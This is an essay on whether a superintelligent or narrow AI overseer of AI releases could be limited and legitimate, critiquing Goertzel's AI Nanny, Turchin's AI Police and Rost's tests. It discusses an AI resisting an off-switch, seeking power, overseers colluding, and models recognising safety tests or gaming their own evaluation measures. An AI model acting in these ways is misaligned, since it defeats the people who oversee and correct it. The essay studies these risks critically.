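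People would have no vote on how the Steward kept watch. Goertzel imagined that it might scan everyone's brain in real time for murderous thoughts and ideas about building a rival AI. In extreme cases it might alter the brains of rebellious researchers. He still thought life under a Steward could be a kind of utopia, with small city-states of like-minded people who no longer had to worry about money. But he preferred building an AI that valued joy, growth and choice, and letting it improve itself. The Steward was the fallback if research showed that this was too dangerous. He also worried that a powerful group would build a Steward to serve its own interests.

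In a variant that Goertzel called the "Global Brain Mindplex", the Steward would collect the thoughts of everyone on Earth, combine them with its own and send the results back. People would respond with new thoughts, which it would also collect. This resembles Landemore's plan to have AI models consult humanity, except that the consultation would never end and the overseer would run it. The Steward might learn much more about what people want than it could from a yes-or-no vote. But if 90% of people agreed with the Steward after it had spent ten years sending them ideas, nobody could tell how much of that agreement it had caused.

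### The AI Nanny

Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed a similar system with more power and a deadline. Like a nanny who looks after children until they grow up, it would protect humanity while people worked out how to build superintelligence safely. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge force of robots, with links to factories, self-driving cars and the systems that run buildings. Its designers would give it these goals:

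- help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity;
- prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals;
- avoid changing its goals or rapidly changing its own intelligence;
- avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance;
- listen to thoughtful people who suggest that it is misinterpreting its goals;
- hand over control of the world within 200 years.

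The AI Nanny would hand control to a more intelligent AI, so the public would not necessarily get it back. Goertzel describes the Nanny as only somewhat smarter than people, perhaps as far above them as they are above apes. If the gap is that large, people would find the Nanny very hard to supervise, and they would not grow to match its abilities as children do with a human nanny.

The argument for building the AI Nanny has five premises:

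1. It is impracticable to halt the rapid advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, individuals and small groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. People will become less and less able to monitor technology around the world and prevent disasters.
4. An AI Nanny is much easier to build than a technology that would very probably bring about a good Singularity.
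5. It would be undesirable to restrict new technologies permanently or for a very long time.

### How the premises have held up

Events so far give some support to the premise that nobody can halt technology. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) predicted that governments would not ban AGI research, even after a "Sputnik moment" that made human-level AI look close. They argued that a country that banned it would fall behind its rivals, and that officials would struggle to separate AGI from ordinary software. If officials banned AI trading systems, for example, they would find it hard to stop a hedge fund programmer from slipping in a better algorithm than the approved one. ChatGPT was arguably a Sputnik moment when it appeared in late 2022, and no leading AI power has banned AGI research since. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel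 (2025) called halting development "next to impossible by this point".

But the fact that governments haven't stopped AGI doesn't show that they couldn't. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) points out that not building AGI is in a sense easy, because building it is so difficult and expensive, though competition makes it hard for anyone to stop alone. The US export controls of June 2026 cut off every user of two leading models, so a government can act forcefully against a company when it wants to. The premise is also broader than it needs to be, because governments could ban superintelligence without restricting other technology.

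The premise about small groups looks stronger. In 2018, a Canadian team reported that it had recreated horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. In Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel argues that even an AI less capable than humans could kill everybody, for instance if someone connected buggy code to a powerful country's weapons. But the Canadian team were expert virologists, and Goertzel and Pitt observed that terrorist groups made little use of dangerous technologies, even when instructions were public, because their members seldom had the skills. AI could supply those skills.

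Goertzel and Pitt thought a secret AGI project would be much harder to detect than a nuclear test. But training the most advanced models now requires enormous data centres and chips that only a few companies can make, so outsiders can find the largest projects fairly easily. It is harder for the public to find out what happens inside them, as METR's redacted report on Anthropic showed. That is a good reason to give inspectors more access, and perhaps AI tools, but not to give them an army of robots.

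The premise that an AI Nanny would be comparatively easy to build has held up least well. Goertzel admitted in 2011 that building one would be harder if the designers had only a weak understanding of how their AGI worked. He expected programmers to write explicit goals into the first AGI. Today's leading systems are neural networks that developers train on vast amounts of data, and nobody can reliably determine a trained network's goals by inspecting it. Goertzel and Pitt also conceded that a system with explicit goals might not pursue them.

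A safe AI that stays the same may still be easier to build than a safe one that keeps rewriting itself. But being safer than the alternative may not be enough for an AI that controls the world's robots. Goertzel doubts that large language models will lead to AGI and is developing a different system, Hyperon, which he hopes will be capable of reflection and moral agency. If Hyperon overtook neural networks, the premise would be more plausible. But there might be little time to use it, because Goertzel expects human-level AI around 2029 and superintelligence within months. Somebody would have to build, test and install the AI Nanny worldwide before anyone else built something smarter.

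The last premise is a value judgement, so events can't settle it. It fits awkwardly with the AI Nanny's 200-year term, a figure Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary. Eight generations could live and die under the system, and he suggests relaunching it for another couple of centuries if people still don't know how to proceed safely. The abstract of *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012) even allows for a design that would prevent the Singularity for ever.

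### Whether these systems are limited

Neither of Goertzel's systems is limited in the way that the overseer of the contract-signing agents is:

| | Overseer of the contract-signing agents | Singularity Steward | AI Nanny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Releases of these agents | Anything that might endanger humanity | Dangerous technology, disease, death and scarcity |
| Trigger | Tests find a fault | Its own judgement of the danger | Its own judgement of what threatens its goals |
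| Action | Suspend a release and publish the results | Worldwide surveillance and, in extreme cases, altering brains | Almost anything it can do with surveillance and robots |
| Duration | 60 days | Until it and the vast majority agree to move on | Up to 200 years |
| Who can overrule it | Voters or their legislature | Nobody | Nobody |

The AI Nanny's inhibition against unpopular actions resembles democratic control, but instead of holding a vote, the AI would predict what people would think of an action if they knew about it. Nobody could stop it if it predicted wrongly, or if 55% objected and it didn't count that as a strong majority. The inhibition also wouldn't protect minorities from actions that most people would support.

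The AI Nanny's goal of preventing threatening technologies would give it a reason to stop anyone from building a switch to turn it off, because such a switch would threaten its ability to carry out its goals. Goertzel's only answer is "Oops" when he considers what would happen if somebody discovered a fatal flaw soon after the launch, when it was too late to undo the mistake.

Other critics worry that almost any advanced AI would seek power, because power is useful for most goals. Goertzel replies that this reasoning applies mainly to AIs that compete with rivals of similar strength, whereas the AI Nanny would have no rivals. This reply does little to address the worry, because the designers would build in a drive for power by giving the AI Nanny the goal of remaining smarter and more powerful than everyone else for 200 years.

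Goertzel acknowledges many of these problems. He accepts that the plan would require something like a world government, which one party might impose without others' consent. The builders might also add a secret override to make the system obey only them, though he thinks an open, international and democratic project would make this less likely. He agrees that the idea is odious but compares it to government, which he also considers odious but apparently necessary. The comparison leaves out voters' power to remove a government, whereas an AI Nanny would be a guardian, even if its builders meant it to be temporary.

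By 2025 Goertzel was instead emphasizing the danger of handing control of AGI to a small elite. He argued that development would be safer if thousands or millions of people helped to build and govern it. A single AI in charge of the world's robots would be close to the opposite of that arrangement.

### Turchin's narrower version

Turchin, in *Narrow AI Nanny*, tries to keep the benefits without building a superintelligence. Alexey Turchin, who studies global catastrophic risks, argues that a superintelligent nanny would bring back the problem it was supposed to solve, since people would have to control it too. His version uses "narrow" AI, meaning systems that are good at particular tasks such as searching surveillance data or breaking codes. These systems would work as a global "AI Police" that identified anyone doing forbidden AI research. The plan has four steps:

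1. A country gains a decisive advantage from narrow AI, and knows that it has one.
2. It uses the advantage to take over the world.
3. It sets up the AI Police to watch for dangerous AI, biological weapons and other global risks.
4. It bans advanced AI research or lets it continue slowly along a safe path.

Turchin thinks an intelligence agency in the United States or China would be most likely to do this, and that its advantage might last no more than a year. He doesn't recommend the plan. A country that overestimated its lead could start a world war, and one that succeeded could become a corrupt or totalitarian world government. The AI Police might also fail to watch the people who controlled it. He would much prefer countries to set up a UN committee on global risks, but thinks even that committee would need AI Police.

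Turchin's AI is narrow but would still give its owners broad power. Software that only recognises faces, for example, can help a government find dissidents across a country. His version makes the overseer easier to understand, because people would set its goals and give the orders. The public would then need a way to control those people, and Turchin's plan doesn't provide one.

### Rost's definition

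Rost starts from the opposite end, by defining the most limited role that a superintelligence could have and then asking whether the limits would hold. Rost doesn't propose building such a system. "Bounded superintelligent authority" has to meet all five of these conditions:

1. **Capability and role.** An AI system far more capable than any human or human institution, across a broad range of subjects that matter for government, has a defined role within several levels of government.
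2. **A bounded domain.** A constitution limits its authority to a particular field, such as monitoring existential risks or checking that countries comply with treaties.
3. **Powers left to others.** National, regional and local institutions keep full authority over everything that nobody has explicitly delegated to the system.
4. **Human override.** The constitution lets human institutions restrict, suspend, replace or dissolve the role.
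5. **Reauthorisation.** The role ends unless people renew it at regular intervals.

Suppose a federation of 20 countries gives a superintelligence the job of checking new AI models for existential risk and the power to suspend a release for 60 days. Each country still decides whether its schools may use AI, the federation's parliament can dissolve the role by a simple majority, and the role lapses every four years unless voters renew it. This arrangement would meet Rost's definition. The AI Nanny would meet little more than the definition's first condition.

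The last four conditions are legal limits, so they work only if the system keeps obeying the law. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) asks whether human law would remain sovereign over entities that could plan and act far faster than people can follow. Rost sets part of this problem aside by assuming that the system at least tries to do the job it was given, so the failures Rost finds would arise even with a fairly well-behaved AI.

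### Rost's six tests

Rost applies six tests and considers a proposal inadequate if it fails any of them. One test uses subsidiarity, the principle that a higher authority should do only what lower ones can't do effectively.

| Test | What it asks | Result for a bounded superintelligence | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Does it have the right to make binding decisions? | People could not follow its reasons | Structural; needs new theory |
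| Accountability | Must it explain itself to a body that can impose consequences? | Several checks weaken together | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Nobody has shown how to guarantee this | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | The capability gap gives it unchecked power | Structural; needs new theory |
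| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels can't? | Its mandate tends to grow | Structural; better design might help |
| Resilience | Can everyone else cope if it fails? | One failure could affect everything | Structural; better design might help |

A structural failure comes from the capability gap or the basic arrangement, so better engineering would not remove it. Four of the six tests show structural failures. Rost thinks better design might fix the problems with subsidiarity and resilience, but that legitimacy and non-domination need new political theory.

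In the federation, the mandate could grow in three ways. Parliaments impressed by the system's safety checks might hand it banking supervision as well. During a pandemic, the system might act outside its mandate and succeed, and legislators might then approve what it had done. Or it might show that existential risk depends on energy policy, which depends on trade, until its mandate had no clear limit. Rost proposes a remedy for each: a constitution that is hard to amend, crisis rules written in advance, and an independent body to decide where the mandate ends. Lawyers already know how to write rules like these, but they have never had to enforce them against a party far more intelligent than the judges.

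The resilience problem is that 20 countries would rely on one system, so if a flaw led it to overlook a certain kind of danger, every country would overlook it. Rost proposes dividing the work between several AI systems. Rost cites the 2008 financial crisis, in which weak national supervision and thin capital reserves each made the other worse. Governments later added new layers of supervision, but the international board they set up couldn't enforce its decisions. The countries in the federation might be similarly reluctant to add safeguards once they depended on the system.

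Rost argues that tests taken from democratic theory give varied results for existing institutions, in reply to the possible objection that a superintelligence was bound to fail them. Central banks largely pass the accountability test. The European Commission does less well on non-domination because voters can't easily contest its policies, although member states, courts and the European Parliament can all check it. This is a fair defence of the tests, though it also shows that people live with institutions that don't fully pass them.

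A more serious difficulty is the definition of a "radical" capability gap. Rost counts a gap as radical once the people in charge can no longer evaluate the system well enough for the usual checks to work, so it is nearly true by definition that the checks fail. The definition leaves open whether a particular AI overseer would create a gap that large, which depends on its task as well as its intelligence. A superintelligence that only counted failed payments might be easy to evaluate, but one that judged existential risks probably would not be.

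### A kind master is still a master

Non-domination is a hard test because good behaviour isn't enough to pass it. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies the work of Philip Pettit, the philosopher most responsible for the modern version of the idea. For Pettit, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could make. Interference is arbitrary if the powerful party can do it as it likes, without having to follow the other's interests as the other sees them. A law can restrict people without dominating them if they can effectively contest it.

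In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if people were lucky, computers might "decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow argues that even this outcome would be bad, because "the pets of kind owners are still pets". A dog may roam the house freely, but only while its owner allows it, and people living under a benevolent superintelligence would be in the same position. Pettit's "eyeball test" is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could do this with an AI that had such power over them.

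One reply is that the AI could carry out people's wishes without deciding what they should be, acting as an executive with humanity as the legislature. Sparrow agrees that AI can be a useful tool in this way, but thinks that even if a government listens, a free people must be able to stop it when it fails to convince them and, in the last resort, to overthrow it. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that such a system could defeat attempts to restrain it. If so, whether it followed people's wishes would depend on its own goals.

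The AI's designers might try to make sure that it always wanted to act in people's interests. Sparrow admits that this pushes ideas about freedom to their limits, but says people would still be dominated as long as the AI could harm them if its wishes changed. They would be free only if it could not act against their interests. Locking in its goals might achieve that, but it would also lock in any mistake about what those interests were. Sparrow concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, people should reconsider whether to research AI at all. He allows that there might be circumstances in which they should accept becoming an AI's pets.

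Sparrow's argument shows that benevolence doesn't make an AI ruler acceptable, but it is less decisive against a limited overseer. Chess programs play far better than any human, but they don't dominate chess players, because they have no power over anything except the game. Intelligence leads to domination only if the AI can turn it into power that people can't take back. Sparrow takes the assumption that it can from the literature on superintelligence and doesn't argue for it separately. That assumption is plausible for a system that persuades officials, writes software and controls robots, but much less plausible for one that can only produce a test report.

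It also matters who would hold power without the overseer. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that AI already subjects users to arbitrary and unaccountable power, and that protecting their freedom means giving them ways to hold the powerful to account. An AI overseer could help, for example by exposing a company that hid its agents' failed payments. But it would reduce domination only if people could contest its findings. Otherwise, they would be subject to the overseer's unaccountable power instead.

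Rost agrees that the usual remedies stop working when the capability gap itself is the source of domination. A parliament can replace the head of a central bank, but replacing one superintelligence with another doesn't close the gap. A new theory might show that physical or institutional limits can protect people's freedom even if they can't argue with the system on equal terms, but nobody has yet worked out what those limits would have to be.

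### Several AI overseers

If one AI overseer is too powerful, several might check one another. Rost thinks any workable proposal would probably need this. The federation could have three systems from different developers. Each would test every model and publish its findings. Suspending a model would require two of the three to agree, and any one of them could report that another had broken its rules.

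The arrangement would help people who couldn't judge the systems directly. A patient who can't tell whether a diagnosis is right can still notice that two doctors disagree and ask them why. If the overseers disagreed, the public would likewise know to look more closely. Agreement would be less informative, because systems trained on similar data could all miss the same danger, just as human overseers could if they relied on the same tests.

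The overseers might also compete or collude. Turchin expects two AIs, each backed by a superpower, to restrain dangerous research much less effectively than one would, because both sides might rush to win by building a superintelligence. Overseers that cooperate too well could be just as bad. Rodriguez, introducing a 2025 interview with the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, warns that a handful of superintelligent systems would effectively control everything, including robot armies and the information people see. Three overseers that keep one another in check may be safer than one, but people would be free of domination only if they could settle the overseers' disputes themselves and dismiss all three at once.

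### A less capable overseer with a narrow task

A less capable AI with a narrower job would avoid much of this. It could compare each contract-signing agent's reports with the bank's records and flag any failed payment the agent had left out. If money began to disappear on a Saturday night, the AI could freeze the agents for six hours while officials looked at the evidence. The freeze would then end unless the officials extended it.

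People could check how well this worked even if they couldn't follow every calculation. Officials could plant 100 hidden payments among 10,000 ordinary ones. If the AI found 96 of them and wrongly flagged 20 others, they would know roughly how far to trust it. Rost suggests limiting even a superintelligence to areas where people can judge the results, but warns that a very capable system could influence the measures used to judge it. For instance, it might recognise the planted payments and be careful only with those. A program that can do little except match records is much less likely to do that.

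The drawback is that the AI might be too weak to oversee systems smarter than itself. Critics asked Goertzel how the AI Nanny would notice if somebody built something smarter. He answered that it would be far more intelligent than the people it was watching, like a person supervising a room full of chimps. A less capable overseer would lack that advantage, but it wouldn't need it for some tasks. For example, it could check the bank's records for a payment that a smarter agent had reported.

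No comparable record would show that a superintelligence was planning to escape. Rost cites research in which weaker supervisors could partly oversee stronger models, but partial oversight may not be enough when one failure is irreversible. Officials couldn't test the overseer on real takeovers, because they couldn't let even one happen. They could stage artificial ones, but a superintelligence might recognise them as tests. A narrow AI could still collect useful evidence before a release, but it couldn't establish that the release was safe, so the legislature would have to decide whether to allow the release without that assurance.

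## What would make the overseer legitimate

A legislature that has to decide without proof of safety may want a more capable overseer than a program that matches payment records. But greater ability wouldn't by itself give the overseer a right to stop releases. Estlund calls this mistaken inference the expert/boss fallacy. Legitimacy is the right to make binding decisions. It is easy to confuse with public acceptance, which is people's belief that someone has that right.

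### The right to decide and public acceptance

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses "legitimacy" to mean acceptance and argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could fail to gain it. Social media platforms gave far more people a way to speak and organise, yet the public still asked why a handful of companies should set the rules.

An institution can have the right to decide without being widely accepted. In 1954 the US Supreme Court ruled that states could not segregate public schools by race. The Court had the constitutional authority to make that ruling, but many white Southerners rejected it. In 1957 President Eisenhower had to send soldiers to escort nine Black students into a school in Little Rock, Arkansas.

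People can also accept an authority that has no right to rule. Abiri cites a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang in which Chinese respondents saw policies, including online censorship, as more legitimate when they took a legal form, even without guaranteed rights or independent courts. A popular AI assistant might similarly persuade most of a country to obey an overseer that nobody had voted for.

An overseer needs both the right to restrain people and their acceptance of that right. It wrongs the people it restrains if it has no right to do so. If developers didn't accept its authority, it would have to force them to comply with every halt, and some would move their servers abroad.

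### Two candidates for the same office

Suppose voters must choose between a panel of nine human experts and a superintelligence that sincerely tries to do the job, for an office whose only power is to halt a release for 60 days. Political theory offers at least four grounds on which either candidate might have the right to halt a release, and each requires people to be able to check different things. One ground is public justification, and Rawls and Habermas each give a version of it.

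| Ground | The office has the right if... | What people must be able to check |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic authorisation | The public gave it the power and can take it back | The vote was fair, the office keeps to its mandate, and a vote to end it would take effect |
| Public justification (Rawls) | All reasonable citizens could accept the basis on which it acts | What its reasons are and whether they support the halt |
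| Public justification (Habermas) | The rules it applies came from discussion among free and equal citizens | Where the rules came from and whether the office is really applying them |
| Service (Raz) | Following it helps people do what they already have reason to do | Its record, compared with what would have happened otherwise |
| Good results (Scharpf) | It solves problems that people share | The results, and whether they are measured in a sensible way |

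### Authorisation that voters can withdraw

Voters can approve a law that creates the office, and repeal it later. This avoids Estlund's objection because the office's authority comes from the vote, not from its members' knowledge. On Christiano's view of equal votes, the vote also gives people who opposed the law a reason to obey it.

A human panel can meet this standard, though existing bodies don't always. Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that ministers set up Britain's AI Security Institute without legislation and that its mandate changed twice in 15 months. Even if the institute tests models well, it would need a law to give it the right to halt one.

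The superintelligence could win the same vote as the panel, and people could check some of its conduct just as easily. They could see, for example, that a 61-day halt was too long no matter who ordered it. The capability gap matters more when voters ask whether they still need the office. The panel's members can disagree in public, and rival experts can judge whether the country would be safe without them. But if only the superintelligence understands the dangers, voters will have to rely on its own account of what would happen if they dismissed it.

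Rost argues that authorisation exists in name only when people can't meaningfully contest what an authority does. This claim is too strong for a halt whose length and reasons anyone can check, but it fairly describes a vote to renew an office when voters' only evidence comes from the office itself.

### Reasons and public discussion

The American philosopher John Rawls thought political power was legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could endorse. Officials should therefore defend their most important decisions with reasons that don't depend on one religion or philosophy. These can include uncontroversial scientific findings.

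"The agents hid 12 failed payments in every 1,000, and the law allows one" is a reason of this kind. Even a citizen who would happily take the risk can follow the reasoning. "God forbids machines to make promises" is not such a reason, because citizens of other faiths have no reason to accept it.

Either candidate could give the reason about payments. But suppose the superintelligence predicts that the agents will cause a banking collapse in six years, through thousands of small changes in how companies behave. Rost argues that people couldn't fully assess such a justification, so they couldn't tell whether reasonable citizens could accept it. A defender might reply that Rawls's test applies to the constitution, and that citizens could endorse a law letting a trusted machine act on reasons they can't follow. But citizens would still need a way to tell whether the machine was following that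 law.

For Habermas, a law is legitimate if people can trace it back to discussion among free and equal citizens. A citizens' assembly might debate what counts as hiding a payment and agree on a rule, which the legislature then adopts. The panel could apply the rule and answer objections at a public hearing.

Rost objects that a superintelligence is not a participant in human discussion. This matters less if the overseer applies rules people have written than if it writes its own. A harder problem is that a superintelligence might be too good at arguing. Habermas wanted the better argument to win, but people who lost every argument to it couldn't tell whether the superintelligence was right or just very persuasive.

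### Helping people do what they have reason to do

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its instructions than by relying on their own judgement. On this view, people don't need to understand the authority's reasoning. For example, a shopkeeper already has reason to avoid agents that hide failed payments but has no way to test them. If the panel's halts keep bad agents out of the shop more reliably than guesswork would, the shopkeeper has reason to respect the halts.

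Raz made an exception for matters that people should decide for themselves even if they decide badly. Whether a society should build a superintelligence may be one of them.

People still need to be able to assess the authority's record. That is difficult for an office that halts releases, because nobody sees what a halted release would have done. Suppose one release in 100 would cause a disaster if nobody stopped it. A good overseer catches nine out of ten of these, and a useless one catches none. The chance of getting through 100 releases without a disaster is then:

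- about 90% with the good overseer (0.999¹⁰⁰);
- about 37% with the useless one (0.99¹⁰⁰).

A clean record is therefore only about two and a half times as likely with the good overseer as with the useless one. The useless overseer's chance of a clean record would fall to 5% only after about 300 releases.

Other experts can help fill this gap for the panel by repeating its tests on the releases it halted. A superintelligence could influence how people measure its record, and Rost argues that its interventions may also change the world so much that nobody can work out what would have happened without it. Central banks also change the economies they are judged on, but legislators with their own economists can still form a view of how well the banks have done. Developers also upgrade AI systems, so one version's record is weak evidence about the next.

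### Good results

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished government by the people from government for the people. An institution can gain legitimacy as government for the people by solving problems they share. Rost considers good results the strongest case for giving AI a role in government. If the superintelligence stopped nine dangerous releases out of ten and the panel only five, people would have a serious reason to prefer the superintelligence.

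People would need a standard for judging the results and a way to notice when the office fell short. Counting payment frauds wouldn't be enough, because an overseer that halted every release would get a perfect score. Economists could propose a measure that also counts what customers lose through needless halts, and banks or consumer groups could criticise it. But Rost argues that with a radical capability gap, perhaps only the superintelligence would understand whether a measure captured what people cared about, so people would need its help to judge the measure. This problem is worst for subtle harms, such as people gradually losing the ability to run their own businesses, which are harder to notice than missing savings.

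Good results are also better evidence that an overseer is competent than that it has a right to oversee. A stranger who repairs a roof without asking may do excellent work, but the owner can still order the stranger to stop. Rost cites Scharpf's work on the European Union, whose legitimacy depended almost entirely on results, and notes that such legitimacy becomes fragile once people disagree about whether the results are good.

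A panel that explains its decisions badly may still earn legitimacy through a good record. The superintelligence has less chance to do this, because people would have to evaluate it independently to follow its reasons, assess its record or measure its results. Its legitimacy would have to depend mainly on the vote that created it and on how many of its halts people could check.

### Hidden reasoning and incomprehensible reasoning

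People may not be able to see an overseer's reasons because a company keeps them secret or because researchers can't yet interpret the system. Rost calls this opacity. A law could force the company to publish its method, and better research might reveal how the system works. Reasoning is incomprehensible if no human could follow it even with access to every step. A judge's 200-page opinion is hard to read, but a diligent reader can follow it because judges think much like other people.

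Rost's comparison of existing ways of governing AI finds six kinds of opacity:

| Obstacle | Rost's example | Would disclosure be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| A company keeps its method secret | Sentencing software | Yes |
| Officials have too much to review | More than 1,250 AI medical devices authorised in the United States | Partly |
| Technical bodies turn legal principles such as "fairness" into standards | The EU's AI Act | Partly |
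| Inspectors have nothing physical to count | Using nuclear inspections as a model for AI | No |
| The system recognises tests and changes its behaviour | Models that Britain's AI Security Institute tests | No |
| Companies set, run and interpret their own tests | AI companies' voluntary commitments | No |

The last three obstacles are serious, but they don't show that any reasoning is incomprehensible. An outside examiner could address the problem of companies assessing their own work. Rost cites research in which leading models recognised safety tests with nearly 80% accuracy, and treats this kind of behaviour as the beginning of incomprehensibility. But a model that behaves well only during tests may be hiding a very simple plan.

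Rost expects a superintelligence's reasoning to be incomprehensible because it would lose its advantage if it could reason only in ways people can follow. But people can often check an answer without knowing how it was found. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,051 may take a while, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. Similarly, a superintelligence might find a fault through reasoning nobody can follow, then publish 12 instructions that make the agents empty a customer's account. Any competent engineer could confirm the fault by running those instructions.

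This kind of check suits an overseer that can only halt releases, because a single demonstrated fault can justify a halt. The law could require a demonstration that an independent team can repeat, and let the overseer publish a warning when it has none. Demonstrations would not help people judge its decisions to leave a release alone, since no single demonstration can show that a system is safe. And if the prediction of a banking collapse were correct but impossible to demonstrate, the agents would still go on sale unless voters or legislators acted on the warning.

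### *State v. Loomis*

A Wisconsin case shows that people may fail to uncover a system's reasoning even when they could probably follow it. Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned this when refusing probation and imposed sentences totalling 11 years, six in confinement and five under supervision.

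Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he couldn't check the scores because the developer, Northpointe, treated its method as a trade secret. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against him in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). He could check the report's 21 questions and answers, including one that recorded 12 arrests, and argue that the scores were wrong, but he couldn't find out how much each answer counted.

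The court did limit the use of COMPAS. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing the scores must also warn judges that the method is secret and that studies have raised concerns about racial bias.

COMPAS had a weak claim on each of the four grounds. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections had chosen it for corrections officers, not for sentencing judges. COMPAS's developer hid how it calculated the scores. The state had not yet checked their accuracy on its own population, and studies elsewhere had reached conflicting results. In her concurrence, Justice Shirley Abrahamson cited one study in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests did just as well as COMPAS.

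Abrahamson also wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers, yet the court refused Northpointe's request to file a brief. The company might have kept its formula secret anyway, but the court gave up a chance to learn more. *Algorithmic Injustice*, a law journal article, argues that the court failed to protect Loomis's right to due process. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017 (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*).

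The Wisconsin court relied on judges to have their own reasons for a sentence. The trial judge said the sentence would have been exactly the same without the scores, but people often can't tell how much a number has influenced them. A judge who is warned that the scoring method is secret also can't tell from the warning how far to discount the result.

A similar rule could let legislators extend an overseer's halt beyond 60 days only if they had reasons that didn't depend on the overseer's word. If the overseer were a human panel, they could get these reasons from a second team of testers. If the overseer were a superintelligence acting on a prediction that nobody else could assess, they might have no independent reasons. Publishing its calculations might not help, although publishing Northpointe's formula would probably have helped Loomis.

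### Rules that people recognise as their own

Abiri thinks the law can help AI earn acceptance but can't create trust. Published, stable and consistently applied rules are a start, but in the Chinese study, legal form contributed less to acceptance than giving people a voice and treating them neutrally and with respect. Abiri also warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which organisations publish policies and set up review boards that change very little.

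Abiri therefore proposes three principles:

- **Integration:** A body that people already regard as authoritative, such as a legislature, makes the rules.
- **Familiarity:** The rules and reasons appear in plain language and in forms that people know, with a record of every change.
- **Contestation:** People can challenge a decision and get an impartial second look.

For the agents, the legislature rather than the developer would define what counts as a hidden payment. The overseer would publish a short list of faults that lead to a halt, and a developer or supplier could ask for a review.

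Abiri accepts that people can't always have an explanation of every decision. General principles, short letters giving reasons and a chance to appeal could take its place. This is sensible if someone can check the letters against the facts. A superintelligence could write a clear and friendly letter about any decision, and people might accept a bad decision because the letter was so good. Of the three principles, integration does the most to give the overseer a right to act, because it gives control of the rules to people the public can vote out.

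### Evidence on public acceptance

Surveys suggest that many people trust AI but few want it to decide for them. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* draws on seven rounds of consultation with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Its headline finding is that 58% trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* describes the same result as 58% trusting their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusting elected officials to do so. If these were yes-or-no answers, the share who trusted the chatbot but not elected officials could be from 30% to 58%, depending on how many people trusted both.

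Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that in one round of 1,052 participants, nearly 38% thought AI could make better decisions for them than government representatives. Yet only 3.7% would let AI make the choice, according to CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (2026). That article doesn't give the exact question, so the figure is only a rough guide. Still, many people seem to share Estlund's view that knowing best doesn't give anyone the right to rule. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* reports a similar pattern in Britain and Japan, where people were open to members of parliament using AI as a tool but strongly resisted letting it make decisions.

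Trust in chatbots may not extend to an AI overseer. The Collective Intelligence Project found that 55% of people trusted chatbots but only about 34% trusted AI companies, and an AI company would probably build the overseer.

Decision-making by human experts is popular in many countries. The political scientist Pascal König cites 2008 data from the European Union in which the share of people who viewed it positively ranged from 20% to 90% and was above half in 19 of 27 countries. These figures are old, and people may like the idea of experts more than a particular panel that had just halted a product they used.

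Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, showed 1,205 Germans different ways of choosing sites for wind turbines. In one, human decision-makers worked with a citizens' council. In another, AI helped the decision-makers by analysing data, including data on local opinion. On a five-point scale of how much influence citizens had, the version with the council got a middling score of about 3.0, and the one with AI about 2.8. The researchers caution that the difference may reflect the council more than the AI.

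There was no detectable difference in how fair people thought the two processes were or how good they expected their results to be. Presenting energy supply as a national security issue didn't detectably make people more willing to accept AI, so a government can't assume a crisis will win support for an AI overseer.

*Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) describes an earlier experiment with 572 people that compared decisions made by EU politicians alone, by AI alone and by both together. Participants thought citizens had the most say when politicians decided alone.

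An overseer will also need the cooperation of people who disagree with its decisions. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 181 participants, all of whom saw decisions that went against their preferences. Using a display that combined predicted support for a policy with other people's personal experiences made participants see the decisions as more legitimate. An overseer could similarly publish its test results alongside the stories of suppliers who had lost money. A manipulative overseer could also make its decisions seem more legitimate by carefully choosing which stories to publish.

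None of these studies covered an office that could only halt a release. People might accept such an office more readily than an AI that chose policies, because they would give up less.

### Drafting, ratifying and renewing the charter

A founding charter should come from people who won't gain power from it. That rules out the developers, the proposed experts and the superintelligence. The legislature could ask a citizens' assembly to write the draft with technical advice, then either adopt each part or publish its reasons for changing it, as Abiri recommends. Before anyone votes, two independent teams could apply the draft to 20 past releases. If the teams disagreed about whether to halt eight of the releases, the draft's triggers for halting a release would be too vague.

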